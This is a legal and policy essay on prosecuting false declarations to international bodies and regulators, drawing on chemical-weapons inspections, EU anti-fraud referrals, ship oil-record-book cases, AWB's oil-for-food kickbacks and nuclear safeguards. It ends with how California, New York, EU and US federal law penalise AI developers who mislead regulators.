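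Samples need similar care. At British plants, the firm's employees take the samples while the inspectors and escorts watch, and samples leave the site only as a last resort. The Convention allows the inspected state to keep part of each sample or take a duplicate, so a government laboratory could test a sealed portion and send its own scientist to court. However, this would do little to prove the 5 missing tonnes, because a sample can show which chemical is in a tank, but only the records can show how much the plant made last year.

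A defence lawyer may also object that the police used the treaty to avoid the normal rules on searches. Under the kit, a judge must grant a warrant for an international inspection if the Convention's conditions are met, and these do not include suspicion of a crime. This is reasonable for routine verification, but a court might exclude the evidence if officials had already decided to prosecute and arranged the inspection to avoid needing a criminal warrant. Once officials suspect a crime, they should call in investigators with ordinary criminal powers. The kit's provision 3.2 also lets the authorities demand information needed to enforce the law, though forcing people to answer raises the problem of self-incrimination.

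### Evidence in another country

Provision 5.5 of the kit is the OPCW's main suggestion for cross-border cases. It authorises a state's crime prevention, criminal justice and treaty officials to work with their counterparts abroad and with international organisations. The officials may ask for data on the nature, quantity and use of scheduled chemicals, on where consignments went, and on the people who made, delivered or traded the chemicals. That covers what a British investigator would want to know about the German customer.

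The provision is less useful at trial. A state may share such data with another state only if the two have a reciprocity agreement and the recipient gives assurances about how it will use them. The recipient can use the data in criminal proceedings only if it obtained them under the rules on international judicial cooperation. An official could learn informally that the German records show 12 tonnes, but would then have to request the records formally to use them in court. Sharing with an international organisation requires no reciprocity agreement, but a national law cannot oblige the OPCW to reply.

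European Union countries have faster tools. A prosecutor in one state can use a European Investigation Order to have evidence gathered in another, normally within 90 days of the second state's decision to carry out the order. Agence Europe's *Eurojust activity continues to grow in 2025* reports that nearly half the cases opened that year by Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, involved such an order. Eurojust also supported a record 412 joint investigation teams in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurojust reports 60% rise in cross-border crime cases since 2020*. In these teams, investigators from several countries work on one case and can share evidence without a separate request each time. The UK no longer takes part in the order system, and most OPCW members never did.

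Administrative investigators can sometimes do much of this work before a prosecutor is involved. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, followed up Polish suspicions about used vehicles declared for export to Türkiye. It checked customs and transport data with several non-EU countries, found that 766 vehicles had never entered the countries named in their export papers, and eventually located them in Russia. The findings led to criminal investigations in three member states, according to OLAF (2026).

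### How often prosecutors act on referrals

The best long-run figures on referrals come from OLAF. It investigates fraud against the EU budget, much of it involving false subsidy claims or customs declarations, but it cannot charge anyone. If it finds enough evidence of a crime, it can send a national prosecutor a judicial recommendation. It told the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, that its recommendations are not binding and that authorities "retain full discretion".

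The first row of the table comes from a 2019 report by the European Court of Auditors, the second from OLAF.

| Period | Recommendations | Decisions by national authorities | Indictments | Dismissals | Indictments as a share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2016 | 541 | 308 | 137 | 171 | 25% |
| 2021–2025 | 145 | 73 | 27 | 46 | 19% |

The result is usually stated as a share of decisions, which was 44.5% in the first period and 37% in the second. This leaves out undecided cases, which made up 43% of the total in the first period and half in the second. The most recent of these may need more time. The two periods are also hard to compare, because since 2021 most of OLAF's criminal cases have gone to a new European prosecutor. The auditors could find no figures on convictions for the earlier period.

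Results vary between countries, though the number of cases is often very small. BTA's *Bulgaria Brings No Charges on EU Anti-Fraud Office Recommendations Since 2021* reports that Bulgarian authorities had dropped five of the cases sent to them by the office, known as OLAF, and that a sixth was still pending.

OLAF analysed recommendations from 2008 to 2015 and recorded why prosecutors dismissed cases. In 56% of dismissals, prosecutors thought the evidence was insufficient. In 22%, the conduct was not a crime under national law, the problem that a well-drafted offence would solve. In another 14%, the time limit had passed. Most of the rest were low priorities.

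The auditors doubted that these labels fully explained the problem. National officials, academics and EU staff told them that the main problem was the age of the cases. In 2017 OLAF took about two months to select a case and 22 to investigate it. If it first heard of a fraud a year after the event, prosecutors received the file two years later and still had to do their own investigation. OLAF's reports have the same standing in criminal courts as those of national administrative inspectors. In some countries this makes them inadmissible, so prosecutors have to collect the evidence again.

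Prosecutors in four member states told the auditors they usually heard nothing from OLAF until its final report arrived, and would have liked to know much earlier. This suggests the handover was a large part of the problem. National prosecutors were willing to charge people with this kind of fraud when their own authorities found it. In Poland alone they brought 446 indictments for fraud involving EU money between 2013 and 2016, while OLAF's recommendations led to about 17 indictments a year across the EU. OLAF probably gets harder cases, but that can hardly explain all the difference.

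The World Bank also refers suspected bribery and fraud to national authorities, but its annual reports mostly cover the firms it has barred from its projects, with much less on what prosecutors did with the referrals. Without a count of referrals and outcomes, nobody can tell whether the Padma case was typical.

### A prosecutor for the EU's own money

Weak results from national prosecutions were one of the main arguments for a European prosecutor. When the European Commission proposed the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) in July 2013, it pointed out that only a little over 40% of prosecutions for offences against the EU budget succeeded on average, with wide differences between countries. Some governments objected to giving up control over prosecutions, so 20 member states went ahead without the others in 2017. The office started work in June 2021 and now has 24 members, all the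 EU states except Denmark, Hungary and Ireland.

The EPPO's prosecutors work inside the member states and bring their cases in national courts. They must open an investigation if there are reasonable grounds to suspect an offence within the office's powers. A panel at its headquarters in Luxembourg decides whether to drop a case, and it can do so only for reasons listed in the EPPO's founding regulation, such as an expired time limit or a lack of evidence. This leaves national officials few opportunities to quietly abandon a case.

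EPPO's *Operational Activity* (2026) breaks down the reports it received and the cases it opened in 2025 by who sent the report. EU institutions and agencies sent 143 reports, and the office opened 102 cases on reports from them. National authorities sent 2,107, which led to 1,661 cases, while private parties sent 4,629, which led to only 208. By OLAF's own count, 59% of the 93 reports it sent the EPPO that year led to an investigation, a lower rate than for EU institutions and agencies as a whole. That is still higher than the 25% of recommendations that led to an indictment under the old system, but opening an investigation is a much lower bar.

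The later stages look strong so far. According to EPPO (2026), the office filed 275 indictments in 2025, a third more than in 2024, and had 517 cases at trial at the end of the year. Courts reached 168 final decisions, including 159 convictions and 8 acquittals. The conviction rate will probably fall somewhat as harder cases finish, because the simplest cases tend to end first. It is also too early to say how many of the 3,602 open investigations will reach court.

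The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) has not solved the problem of lost referrals. The Romanian newspaper Bursa, in its account of an audit of the EU's anti-fraud bodies (*European Court of Auditors*), reports that the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) had dismissed 2,252 allegations under its own rules. The auditors could not establish whether the EPPO had received them, because the two offices' case systems are not connected. Only the EPPO can make the final decision on whether such an allegation describes a crime.

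A worldwide body is very unlikely to get a prosecutor like the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO). The EPPO depends on a directive that defines the same offences for its members, on courts that already recognise each other's judgments, and on 182 active prosecutors in national posts. Some of the EPPO's rules could still go into an ordinary treaty.

### Rules that would keep a case moving

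A treaty could require states to prosecute referred cases or explain why they did not. An absolute duty to prosecute would be a mistake, because some referrals will be weak and no independent prosecutor should have to charge someone without evidence. Extradition treaties often take a better approach, requiring a state to submit the case to its prosecutors, who then decide as they would in any serious domestic case. A prosecutor who declined would have to give reasons. For years national authorities did not have to tell OLAF why they had dropped a case, and the reasons they recorded varied greatly in detail. A short list of standard reasons, like the EPPO's, would show whether a country had a gap in its law or a shortage of investigators. The prosecutor could send the reasons in confidence, to protect people who have not been charged, and the international body could publish the totals.

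Deadlines would help most with cases that would otherwise be left undecided. A state might have six months to say whether it had opened an investigation. A deadline for bringing charges would be riskier, since it could push prosecutors to drop complicated cases. The international body needs a deadline as well. OLAF's experience suggests that it should alert a prosecutor as soon as it suspects a crime, rather than after finishing its own report. In a recent case at the Greek port of Piraeus, where importers had evaded €322 million in duties on about 865,000 electric bicycles, OLAF reported early signs of organised fraud to the EPPO, and the two then worked in parallel. But early alerts will sometimes put innocent firms under criminal investigation because of a bookkeeping error.

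Early contact is easier if both sides know whom to call. Each state could name a liaison prosecutor, and the body could employ a few lawyers who know what national courts require. In most countries, the liaison role would be a small part of one person's job. Before a visit, the liaison prosecutor could tell inspectors which documents officials should copy and whose notes a court would accept. Naming these contacts is the cheapest of the four remedies and probably the best place to start, since it addresses the complaint that national prosecutors made about OLAF.

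A standing waiver of immunity for testimony would be harder to agree. The treaty would say in advance that inspectors may give evidence in trials for lying to the body, which would spare the Director-General a politically awkward decision in each case. The waiver should cover only what inspectors saw and how they handled samples and records, and should leave intact their protection from arrest and lawsuits. A hostile government could still abuse it by summoning inspectors to a staged trial and questioning them about their methods. The Director-General should therefore be able to refuse on stated grounds, such as a danger to staff or a plainly unfair trial, and inspectors should be able to testify by video from The Hague. Some states will object even with these limits, so escorts should be ready to testify anyway.

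## False declarations that were prosecuted and false declarations that were not

Prosecutors have charged people many times with lying in records that a treaty requires, but nearly all the best-known cases involve ships. Other such lies, some much more serious, have led to small civil penalties or no penalty for the people who told them.

### Oil record books

Water collects at the bottom of a ship's engine room and mixes with leaked oil. MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, allows crews to pump this water into the sea only after a separator has removed nearly all the oil. Larger ships must also log every discharge in an oil record book. Treating the waste or unloading it ashore takes time and money, so some engineers fit a bypass pipe, pump the oily water overboard and write a false entry.

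Kun Yun Jho was chief engineer of the Pacific Ruby, a tanker owned by the American company Overseas Shipholding Group (OSG) and flagged in the Marshall Islands. Another engineer told the US Coast Guard about illegal discharges and said Jho had tampered with the equipment meant to detect them. Inspectors boarded the ship at Port Neches, Texas, discussed the oil record book with Jho and decided that the ship appeared to comply. At a later port call they found evidence that supported the tip. Prosecutors charged Jho and OSG with conspiracy, with lying to Coast Guard officials under section 1001, and with eight counts of failing to maintain an accurate record book.

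Prosecutors did not charge the discharges themselves. The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, which implements MARPOL in the United States, applies to foreign ships only while they are in American waters or ports. The Act also requires enforcement to accord with international law. The trial judge held that this ruled out prosecuting a foreign ship for false entries its crew had made at sea, and dismissed the eight record-book counts. In *United States v. Jho* (2008), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. Judge Emilio Garza reasoned that the duty to "maintain" the record book includes having an accurate one on arrival, because otherwise a crew could escape the law by falsifying the whole book just before entering American waters. On this reading, the crime took place entirely in port. He quoted an earlier decision that had described the core of such a case as "the misrepresentation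 in port".

The trial judge had relied partly on the rule that the law of the flag state, here the Marshall Islands, governs what happens aboard a ship. Garza answered that a merchant ship that voluntarily enters a foreign port becomes subject to that country's law, and that the flag state's authority does not displace that law.

Prosecutors had counted one offence for each of eight port calls, and the appeals court left the trial judge to decide whether that was right. If it was, a single false entry could lead to a new crime every time the ship docked. The U.S. Coast Guard has since advised that, for foreign ships, the date that matters is when the crew presented the book to the boarding team.

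The same court, the Fifth Circuit, later heard the appeal of Fafalios, a chief engineer who had dumped dirty bilge water from the Trident Navigator in international waters. According to the court (2016), this broke international law but was not an offence under the American statute, so the government charged him over the book. He won his appeal because the regulation places the duty to maintain the book on the "master or other person having charge" of the ship, and a chief engineer is neither. Prosecutors can avoid this problem by charging the engineer with helping the master to commit the offence. In *USA v. Korotkiy* (2024) another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, said that courts agree engineers can be charged this way. A dissenting judge thought that to "maintain" a book meant only to preserve it, so an engineer who kept a false book safe on board would have complied.

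### Princess Cruise Lines and the ship surveyor

Princess Cruise Lines, part of the Carnival group, received the largest penalty for this kind of crime. In August 2013 a newly hired British engineer on the Caribbean Princess discovered that colleagues were pumping oily waste into the sea off England through a bypass pipe. He left the ship at Southampton and reported the dumping to the British maritime authorities, who passed his evidence to the US Coast Guard. By the time the ship reached New York, senior engineers had removed the pipe and told their subordinates to lie. They had also run clean seawater through the monitoring equipment so that its digital record would look like that of a lawful discharge. Investigators found that the dumping went back to 2005.

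Princess pleaded guilty to seven felonies in December 2016 and agreed to pay $40 million. The judge awarded $1 million to the engineer. American law lets a court give up to half of a fine under the pollution statute to the person whose information led to the conviction, which gives junior engineers a strong reason to collect evidence.

The company spent five years on probation. In 2019 Princess and Carnival paid another $20 million for violating the terms of that probation, partly because staff on two ships had falsified environmental training records. A further $1 million followed in 2022. The original $40 million penalty had evidently not stopped the falsification of records, though the court would probably never have learned of the later cases without the outside monitoring that came with probation.

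A ship's inspector may also make a false record. Hugo Pena, a private surveyor who inspected ships on behalf of Panama, certified in Florida that a cargo ship met the MARPOL rules, although its oil-water separator did not work. A jury convicted him, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Pena* (2012). He had argued that only Panama could hold him to account for a survey done in its name, but the court held that the United States could prosecute him because he had committed the offence in an American port.

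The US Justice Department prosecuted about 80 shipowners and managers and 59 crew members over MARPOL violations between 2003 and 2008, or around 25 defendants a year, according to an alert that the insurer West P&I circulated in 2008. Prosecutors were still using the same charge in the 2020s, as in *Korotkiy*.

### How AWB misled the United Nations

AWB, formerly the Australian Wheat Board, had the sole right to export Australia's bulk wheat. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions that cut Iraq off from foreign currency. The Council's oil-for-food programme later allowed Iraq to sell oil, but the proceeds went into a UN account that paid suppliers of food and medicine directly. AWB was the programme's largest supplier of humanitarian goods and received more than US$2.3 billion from the account.

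*AWB Ltd in Iraq*, a Parliament of Australia chapter by the chair of a later Senate inquiry, describes how AWB's trucking fees reached the Iraqi government. In July 1999 Iraq's grain board began requiring AWB to pay for trucking the wheat inland. AWB paid the fee to Alia, a Jordanian company that did no trucking in Iraq. Alia kept a commission of 0.25% and passed the rest to the Iraqi government. In November 2000 the Iraqis raised the fee and added a "service" charge of 10% of the contract price. AWB included these charges in the price of the wheat, so the UN account reimbursed it. By 2003 AWB had paid more than US$220 million under 21 contracts. Through these payments Iraq took its own oil money out of the UN account in hard currency, which the sanctions were supposed to prevent.

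AWB lied in its contracts, which gave a price for wheat delivered to silos throughout Iraq but did not disclose that the Iraqi government would receive part of it. AWB sent copies to the Australian foreign ministry, which checked that wheat was a permitted product, forwarded the contracts to New York, and issued export permits once the UN had approved them. The ministry regarded itself as a "post box" and left scrutiny to the UN. UN customs experts examined the prices, but they had little training for the work and, according to Stephen Tully's *Australian Inquiry into Corporate Responsibility for Complicity* (2006), trusted Australia's good name. The ministry and the UN each assumed that the other was checking, which is the weakness of any system in which a national office passes on what firms tell it.

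### How the payments came out

Canada almost exposed the scheme at the start. In late 1999 its diplomats told the UN that Iraq had demanded a similar payment from the Canadian Wheat Board and had said AWB was already paying. A UN official asked the Australian mission to enquire discreetly, and AWB emphatically denied the allegation. The official also examined AWB's contracts but overlooked a clause that mentioned a discharge cost of up to US$12, payable to agents in Iraq. The UN then dropped the matter.

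The full story came out only after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A committee that the UN set up in 2004 under former US Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker found that 2,253 companies had paid Iraq US$1.55 billion in kickbacks on humanitarian goods, about a seventh of it from AWB. The committee did not find that AWB actually knew where its money was going.

Australia then appointed Terence Cole, a former judge, to investigate with powers to compel evidence, and he reached a much harsher conclusion. He had AWB's internal correspondence, including an email explaining that two employees had "wanted to disguise AWB payments into Iraq for trucking fees". Another employee reported after a visit to Baghdad that the higher fee and the service charge were a way to extract more dollars from the UN account. In April 2000, during a dispute over slow unloading, AWB had threatened to bring up the trucking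 fee with the UN unless the grain board agreed to a meeting.

In late 2002 AWB added another hidden charge to two contracts covering a million tonnes of wheat in all. The charge was meant to recover an old Iraqi debt of about US$8 million for another company, Tigris Petroleum. The Cole report, as quoted by Energy News Bulletin, called it "a serious matter to mislead the United Nations" in this way.

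### Was it a crime to mislead the UN?

In Australia, Security Council resolutions bind companies only if domestic law puts them into effect, and no statute required exporters to verify that the contracts they submitted were complete. But Cole held, according to Tully, that AWB had a legal duty of honesty and so could not lawfully deceive the UN to obtain money from an account the UN controlled.

He then had to match this conduct to existing offences. An inquiry cannot convict anyone, so he listed laws that AWB "might" have broken. Most of the laws on his list, which the Parliament of Australia sets out, protect the Australian government from fraud and false statements. The closest fit for a lie to the UN was the state of Victoria's offence of obtaining a financial advantage by deception, which can apply whoever the victim is. But that offence punishes obtaining the money, so prosecutors would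 have had much less to charge if AWB had given the UN the same false contracts and never received a payment.

The defence could also point to the UN's own behaviour. Cole found that the Security Council committee in charge of the sanctions had turned a blind eye to payments in dollars. But he thought that official suspicion would not have protected AWB under the Australian fraud laws. In a paragraph reproduced by the news site Crikey, he wrote that the question is what the Australian government actually knew, not what officials suspected or could have found out.

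### Twenty-eight investigators and no criminal charges

The Australian government set up a police taskforce in December 2006 and gave it A$20.3 million for three years. The Australian Senate's *Work undertaken by the Australian Federal Police's Oil for Food Taskforce* (2015) reports that the taskforce had 28 staff at its height and examined about 900,000 pages, and describes the obstacles it faced. Cole had compelled witnesses to give evidence, so prosecutors could not use their testimony, and investigators had to collect the evidence again in a form that courts would accept. Everyone Cole had named as a possible offender declined a formal interview. Bank records, shipping records and other material were abroad, and requests to seven foreign jurisdictions took a long time. AWB also went to court to stop the corporate regulator from handing documents to the police.

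Cole had also had difficulty getting evidence from international bodies. He obtained a limited waiver of immunity for one UN officer, but Volcker's committee would not give him its witness statements.

In 2009 the police asked Peter Hastings, a senior barrister, whether to continue their investigation. He advised that a prosecution would cost too much given its chances of success, and the police closed the investigation that August. Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), ended its own criminal investigation in 2010 and relied on civil proceedings. According to ASIC (2018), courts ordered the former chief executive to pay A$100,000, the chairman A$50,000 and the chief financial officer A$40,000, and temporarily banned all three from managing companies. ASIC dropped its cases against two other executives and lost its case against a third.

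These penalties total less than a thousandth of what AWB paid to Iraq, and none was for lying. The chairman, for example, was penalised for failing to make adequate enquiries about the fees, and the judge was not satisfied that he knew the payments broke the sanctions. Cole's findings about the company were damning, but a court needed proof of what each person knew. A prosecutor who tried to convict the manager of the English plant would face the same problem.

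### The law Australia passed afterwards

Cole recommended a new offence of knowingly or recklessly giving false information in an application to export goods under UN sanctions. He wanted a senior executive to sign the form and to face ten years in prison for signing a false one. The Australian Government (2007) accepted this and extended it to every UN sanctions regime.

The Parliament of Australia's *International Trade Integrity Act 2007* (2007) is one of the best available models for an offence of false declaration. It punishes anyone who gives an Australian government body false or misleading information in connection with a law that enforces UN sanctions. The maximum is ten years in prison, against two for a false chemical declaration under the Australian law of 1994. It also deals with several problems that the chemical weapons statutes leave open:

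- A person who gives false information to someone else commits the offence if he is reckless about whether it will reach a government body. This covers a manager who feeds a wrong number to an honest colleague.
- Omissions count if they make the information misleading.
- The offence applies to Australian citizens and companies anywhere in the world. It reaches a foreigner only if the conduct or its result takes place at least partly in Australia.
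- A permit is treated as never granted if the application was false in a material particular, so the exporter also loses the legal basis for shipments already made.
- Officials can compel people to answer. They cannot use an incriminating answer against the person who gave it, except in a prosecution for giving false information or for refusing to answer. The exception names the right offence, which Kiribati's does not.

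Applicants must also keep their records for five years, and Australian agencies may share what they collect with foreign governments and international organisations.

The Act still does not make it an offence to lie to the UN itself. During the Canadian complaint, AWB gave the UN's office a copy of its standard contract terms to reassure it. If a company sent a false document straight to the UN in New York today, prosecutors would have to show that the sender was at least reckless about whether someone would pass it to an Australian agency. Adding the words "or to the United Nations" would have removed this difficulty.

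### South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a government research institute in Daejeon had enriched uranium with lasers in early 2000 and had not reported it. They had made about 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of 10% and a maximum of 77%. The IAEA estimates that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Other experiments then came to light, including the separation of less than a gram of plutonium in 1982 and the production of undeclared uranium metal.

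The misleading declarations were the state's regular accounts of its nuclear material, which were incomplete. The government said that a small group of scientists had acted without its knowledge. If so, it filed the inaccurate accounts in good faith, as the British government did in the example of the English plant.

The omission surfaced because South Korea's Additional Protocol, which took effect in February 2004, required a much wider declaration that covered research as well as material. Officials had to ask laboratories what they had been doing, and this brought to light the enrichment experiments, which years of ordinary accounting had not revealed. It also helped that the people who answered no longer had much to gain from silence.

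In November 2004 the IAEA's board agreed that South Korea's failures to report the experiments were of serious concern. It also noted that the quantities of nuclear material were small and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. It did not refer South Korea to the Security Council. These decisions concerned the state, and since the Additional Protocol has no penal clause, the board had no reason to ask what would happen to the scientists.

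The unit that kept South Korea's nuclear accounts had been part of the institute where the experiments took place. From late 2004 the government moved the work to a separate agency, which became the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control in 2006. This lasting change was probably more useful than a trial would have been, because an inspector who works for the suspect is unlikely to refer anyone to a prosecutor.

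### Syria amends its declaration

The OPCW never obtained a truthful declaration from Syria's Assad government. The authorities who replaced it in December 2024 let the inspectors in.

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) suggests how much Syria's original declaration had left out. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. By May its teams had visited more than 20 of these and thought that at least four should probably have been declared. They had also interviewed former weapons experts and received 37 sealed boxes of documents, three of which alone held more than 7,500 pages. That month, a team found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several undeclared sites.

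On 15 June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites. On 9 July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation's bodies, which the member states had suspended in 2021. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Fadel Abdulghany, 2026) explains that the 2021 decision would have restored these rights only once the Director-General confirmed that Syria had done everything required of it, including settling every question about its declaration. At the end of June 2026, 19 questions were still open, as many as when Assad fell. In November 2025 the member states had instead allowed the Council to act on the progress made so far.

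No member had lost its rights before Syria, according to *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Hiru News. The suspension does not seem to have worked as a punishment. The Assad government completed none of the required measures in more than three years under suspension, and the truth emerged because that government fell. Restoring the rights early was still sensible, because the new government had opened its sites and archives, and refusing would have led the next government in its position to expect nothing in return for candour.

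Abdulghany, who runs the Syrian Network for Human Rights, points out that the decision does not affect the criminal responsibility of those who carried out the chemical attacks or helped to conceal evidence, which could include the people who wrote the false declaration. Any trial would probably concentrate on the attacks, which are far graver crimes than a false report to the OPCW. The declaration could still be useful as evidence, because what officials chose to hide helps to show what they knew. The handling of the newly found weapons is therefore important. The OPCW wants to destroy them quickly for safety, but Abdulghany argues that its teams should first document the sites and keep samples in a form that a court would accept.

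### Enforcement of chemical weapons laws

Prosecutions under chemical weapons laws have mostly concerned poisons and weapons, as in the case of Carol Anne Bond. Courts have generally convicted chemical suppliers for the supply itself. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol, the chemical that the English plant makes, in the 1980s. From 2005 onwards, Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to more than 16 years. In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies over shipments to Syria of isopropanol, an ordinary solvent that is also an ingredient of sarin. The Antwerp case concerned export licences, and neither case depended on what anyone had declared to the OPCW.

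Britain publishes an annual report on its Chemical Weapons Act. For 2025, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports declarations, licences and five inspections, all without unresolved issues, and mentions no prosecution or fine. The department would be expected to mention a conviction, so there was probably none that year. This is one year in one country, and the lack of convictions may simply mean that firms told the truth.

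But figures in the same report suggest how rarely anyone would find out if they had not. Between 1997 and 2025 the OPCW carried out 48 inspections at British Schedule 2 sites, and organisations filed 348 annual Schedule 2 declarations. On average, a declaring organisation could expect an inspection about once in seven years. Each inspection covers the previous three years, so on these averages more than half of the declared years would never be checked against a plant's records. In practice the OPCW does not visit plants at regular intervals, and it may inspect some more often than others. In 2025 it inspected none of the British Schedule 2 sites.

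A manager who lies about one year therefore has a reasonable chance that no inspector will examine that year. The Coast Guard has a considerable advantage because ships that trade with the United States repeatedly bring their records into port.

### What the prosecuted cases have in common

In each successful prosecution, a country willing to prosecute had a physical connection to the case. The Caribbean Princess, a foreign-flagged ship, polluted the sea off England, but an American court fined its owner because the ship went on to New York. Pena did his survey in Florida. The charge in *Jho* worked only because a tanker must enter a port to deliver its cargo. A false chemical declaration creates no similar connection to another country, so if the home state does not prosecute, nobody will.

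Investigators could also check the ships' records against physical evidence and sensor data. Engineers can falsify a book, but the pipe leaves marks, the waste in the tanks can be measured, and the ship's sensors keep their own log. OPCW inspectors can make a similar check with a mass balance. AWB's false contracts were harder to test, because the price of wheat delivered across a country under sanctions is partly a matter of opinion, and the proof that the trucking fee was a sham was in bank accounts in Jordan.

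Informants also made a difference. The engineer on the Pacific Ruby mattered even more than the inspectors, who had boarded the ship and at first found nothing wrong. The AWB taskforce had hundreds of thousands of documents but no suspect who would talk. Its members were willing and the company was in their own country, so those conditions are evidently not enough. The ship cases may also overstate how often such lies come out, since the only false record books anyone can count are the ones that somebody reported or an inspector noticed.

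Unlike the Australian reform of 2007, American law offers an informant up to half of the fine, which gives a badly paid engineer a reason to speak that can outweigh the loss of his job. But a defence lawyer will tell the jury that the main witness expects to be paid, so prosecutors still need physical evidence such as the pipe.

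## What happens today when an AI developer misstates something to a regulator

California, New York and the European Union have passed AI laws that prohibit developers from making false or misleading statements. The penalties for breaking these rules are monetary and fall on the company rather than the employee who lied. A prosecutor seeking to imprison that employee would have to use an older, general law, such as section 1001, which makes it a crime to lie to the US federal government.

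### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), frontier developers may not say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks that their models pose, or about how they manage those risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not misstate whether they follow their "frontier AI framework", the safety plan the law requires them to publish.

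The ban covers statements to anyone, including those on a company's website, in a press interview, or in the summaries of risk from internally used models that large developers must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General does not have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it "was reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but careless falsehood can break the law. Most of the chemical weapons statutes, by contrast, require at least recklessness.

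The penalty under California's SB 53 is civil and can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies only to large developers, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could face it. SB 53 also bans smaller frontier developers from misstating catastrophic risk, but sets no penalty if they do. The Attorney General might instead sue them under California's general law against unfair business practices, which allows up to $2,500 per violation.

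Legislators considered tougher rules. An early draft of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required a senior officer of each company to certify its compliance every year "under penalty of perjury", which carries up to four years in prison in California. The bill's supporters replaced this with civil penalties before it passed, and the governor vetoed it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 then cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the exemption for good faith.

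SB 53 is weakest when a developer misstates the computing power used to train a model, which determines whether the law applies. Suppose a developer used 1.4 × 10^26 operations but tells California officials that it used 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold of 10^26. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, and a court might well decide that a statement about computing power is not one. The Attorney General would have an easier case over the developer's failure to publish safety reports, because the duty to publish them depends on the true figure.

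### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a ban on "materially false or misleading statements" in the disclosures and documents that the Act requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the ban among the rules for all frontier developers, large or small. The ban's original version covered only knowing falsehoods but expressly included omissions, according to the National Law Review's summary.

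New York's penalties are also civil. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before the 2026 amendment, the maximums were ten times as high.

New York's general criminal law could matter more. It is a crime to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information, and the maximum sentence is four years in prison if the filer also intends to defraud the state. The RAISE Act creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If a manager sent that office a false incident report, prosecutors could consider charging the manager personally, although intent to defraud might be difficult to prove if the manager gained nothing directly.

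### Fines in the EU

The EU's AI Act has two administrative fines for misleading regulators. The larger one applies to companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

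Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission must warn a provider of the fines for misleading answers when it requests information. The provider remains "fully responsible" for such answers even if its lawyers send them.

The smaller fine covers misleading replies to national authorities and to the private bodies that certify risky AI systems. The maximum under Article 99(5) of the EU AI Act is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*).

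The Article 99 fine has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus (European Union, 2026, *Regulation 2026/1744*), kept both dates but postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Authorities can therefore fine companies for misleading answers about these systems well before most of the duties they would ask about begin.

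The Omnibus also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. Under the Omnibus, the office can send a "simple request" for information, which a company may ignore. If the company replies, the information "must be correct and not misleading", and a false reply can lead to the smaller fine. The US Supreme Court applied roughly the same rule to individual citizens in 1969, allowing them to decline to answer but not to lie.

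During an inspection, the AI Office's staff can question employees and record their answers. The office can also order daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company gives correct and complete explanations. But these payments are of little use if nobody notices the lie until the inspection is over.

These rules do not punish the individual who lied, and one sentence in the Omnibus could obstruct a prosecutor who tried to do so under national law. Under that sentence, information that the AI Office collects with its new powers may be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation", so a prosecutor investigating an executive for fraud or forgery would probably have to gather the same documents again.

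### Lying to a federal agency

The United States has no federal law specifically on false statements by AI developers, but section 1001 can apply to what they tell a federal agency. It applies even to statements they had no duty to make, so a developer can be prosecuted for lying in a voluntary federal programme.

Developers now have several ways to make such statements. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the three companies agreed to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate early versions of their models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August 2026 White House meeting on how the government would review frontier models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others attended.

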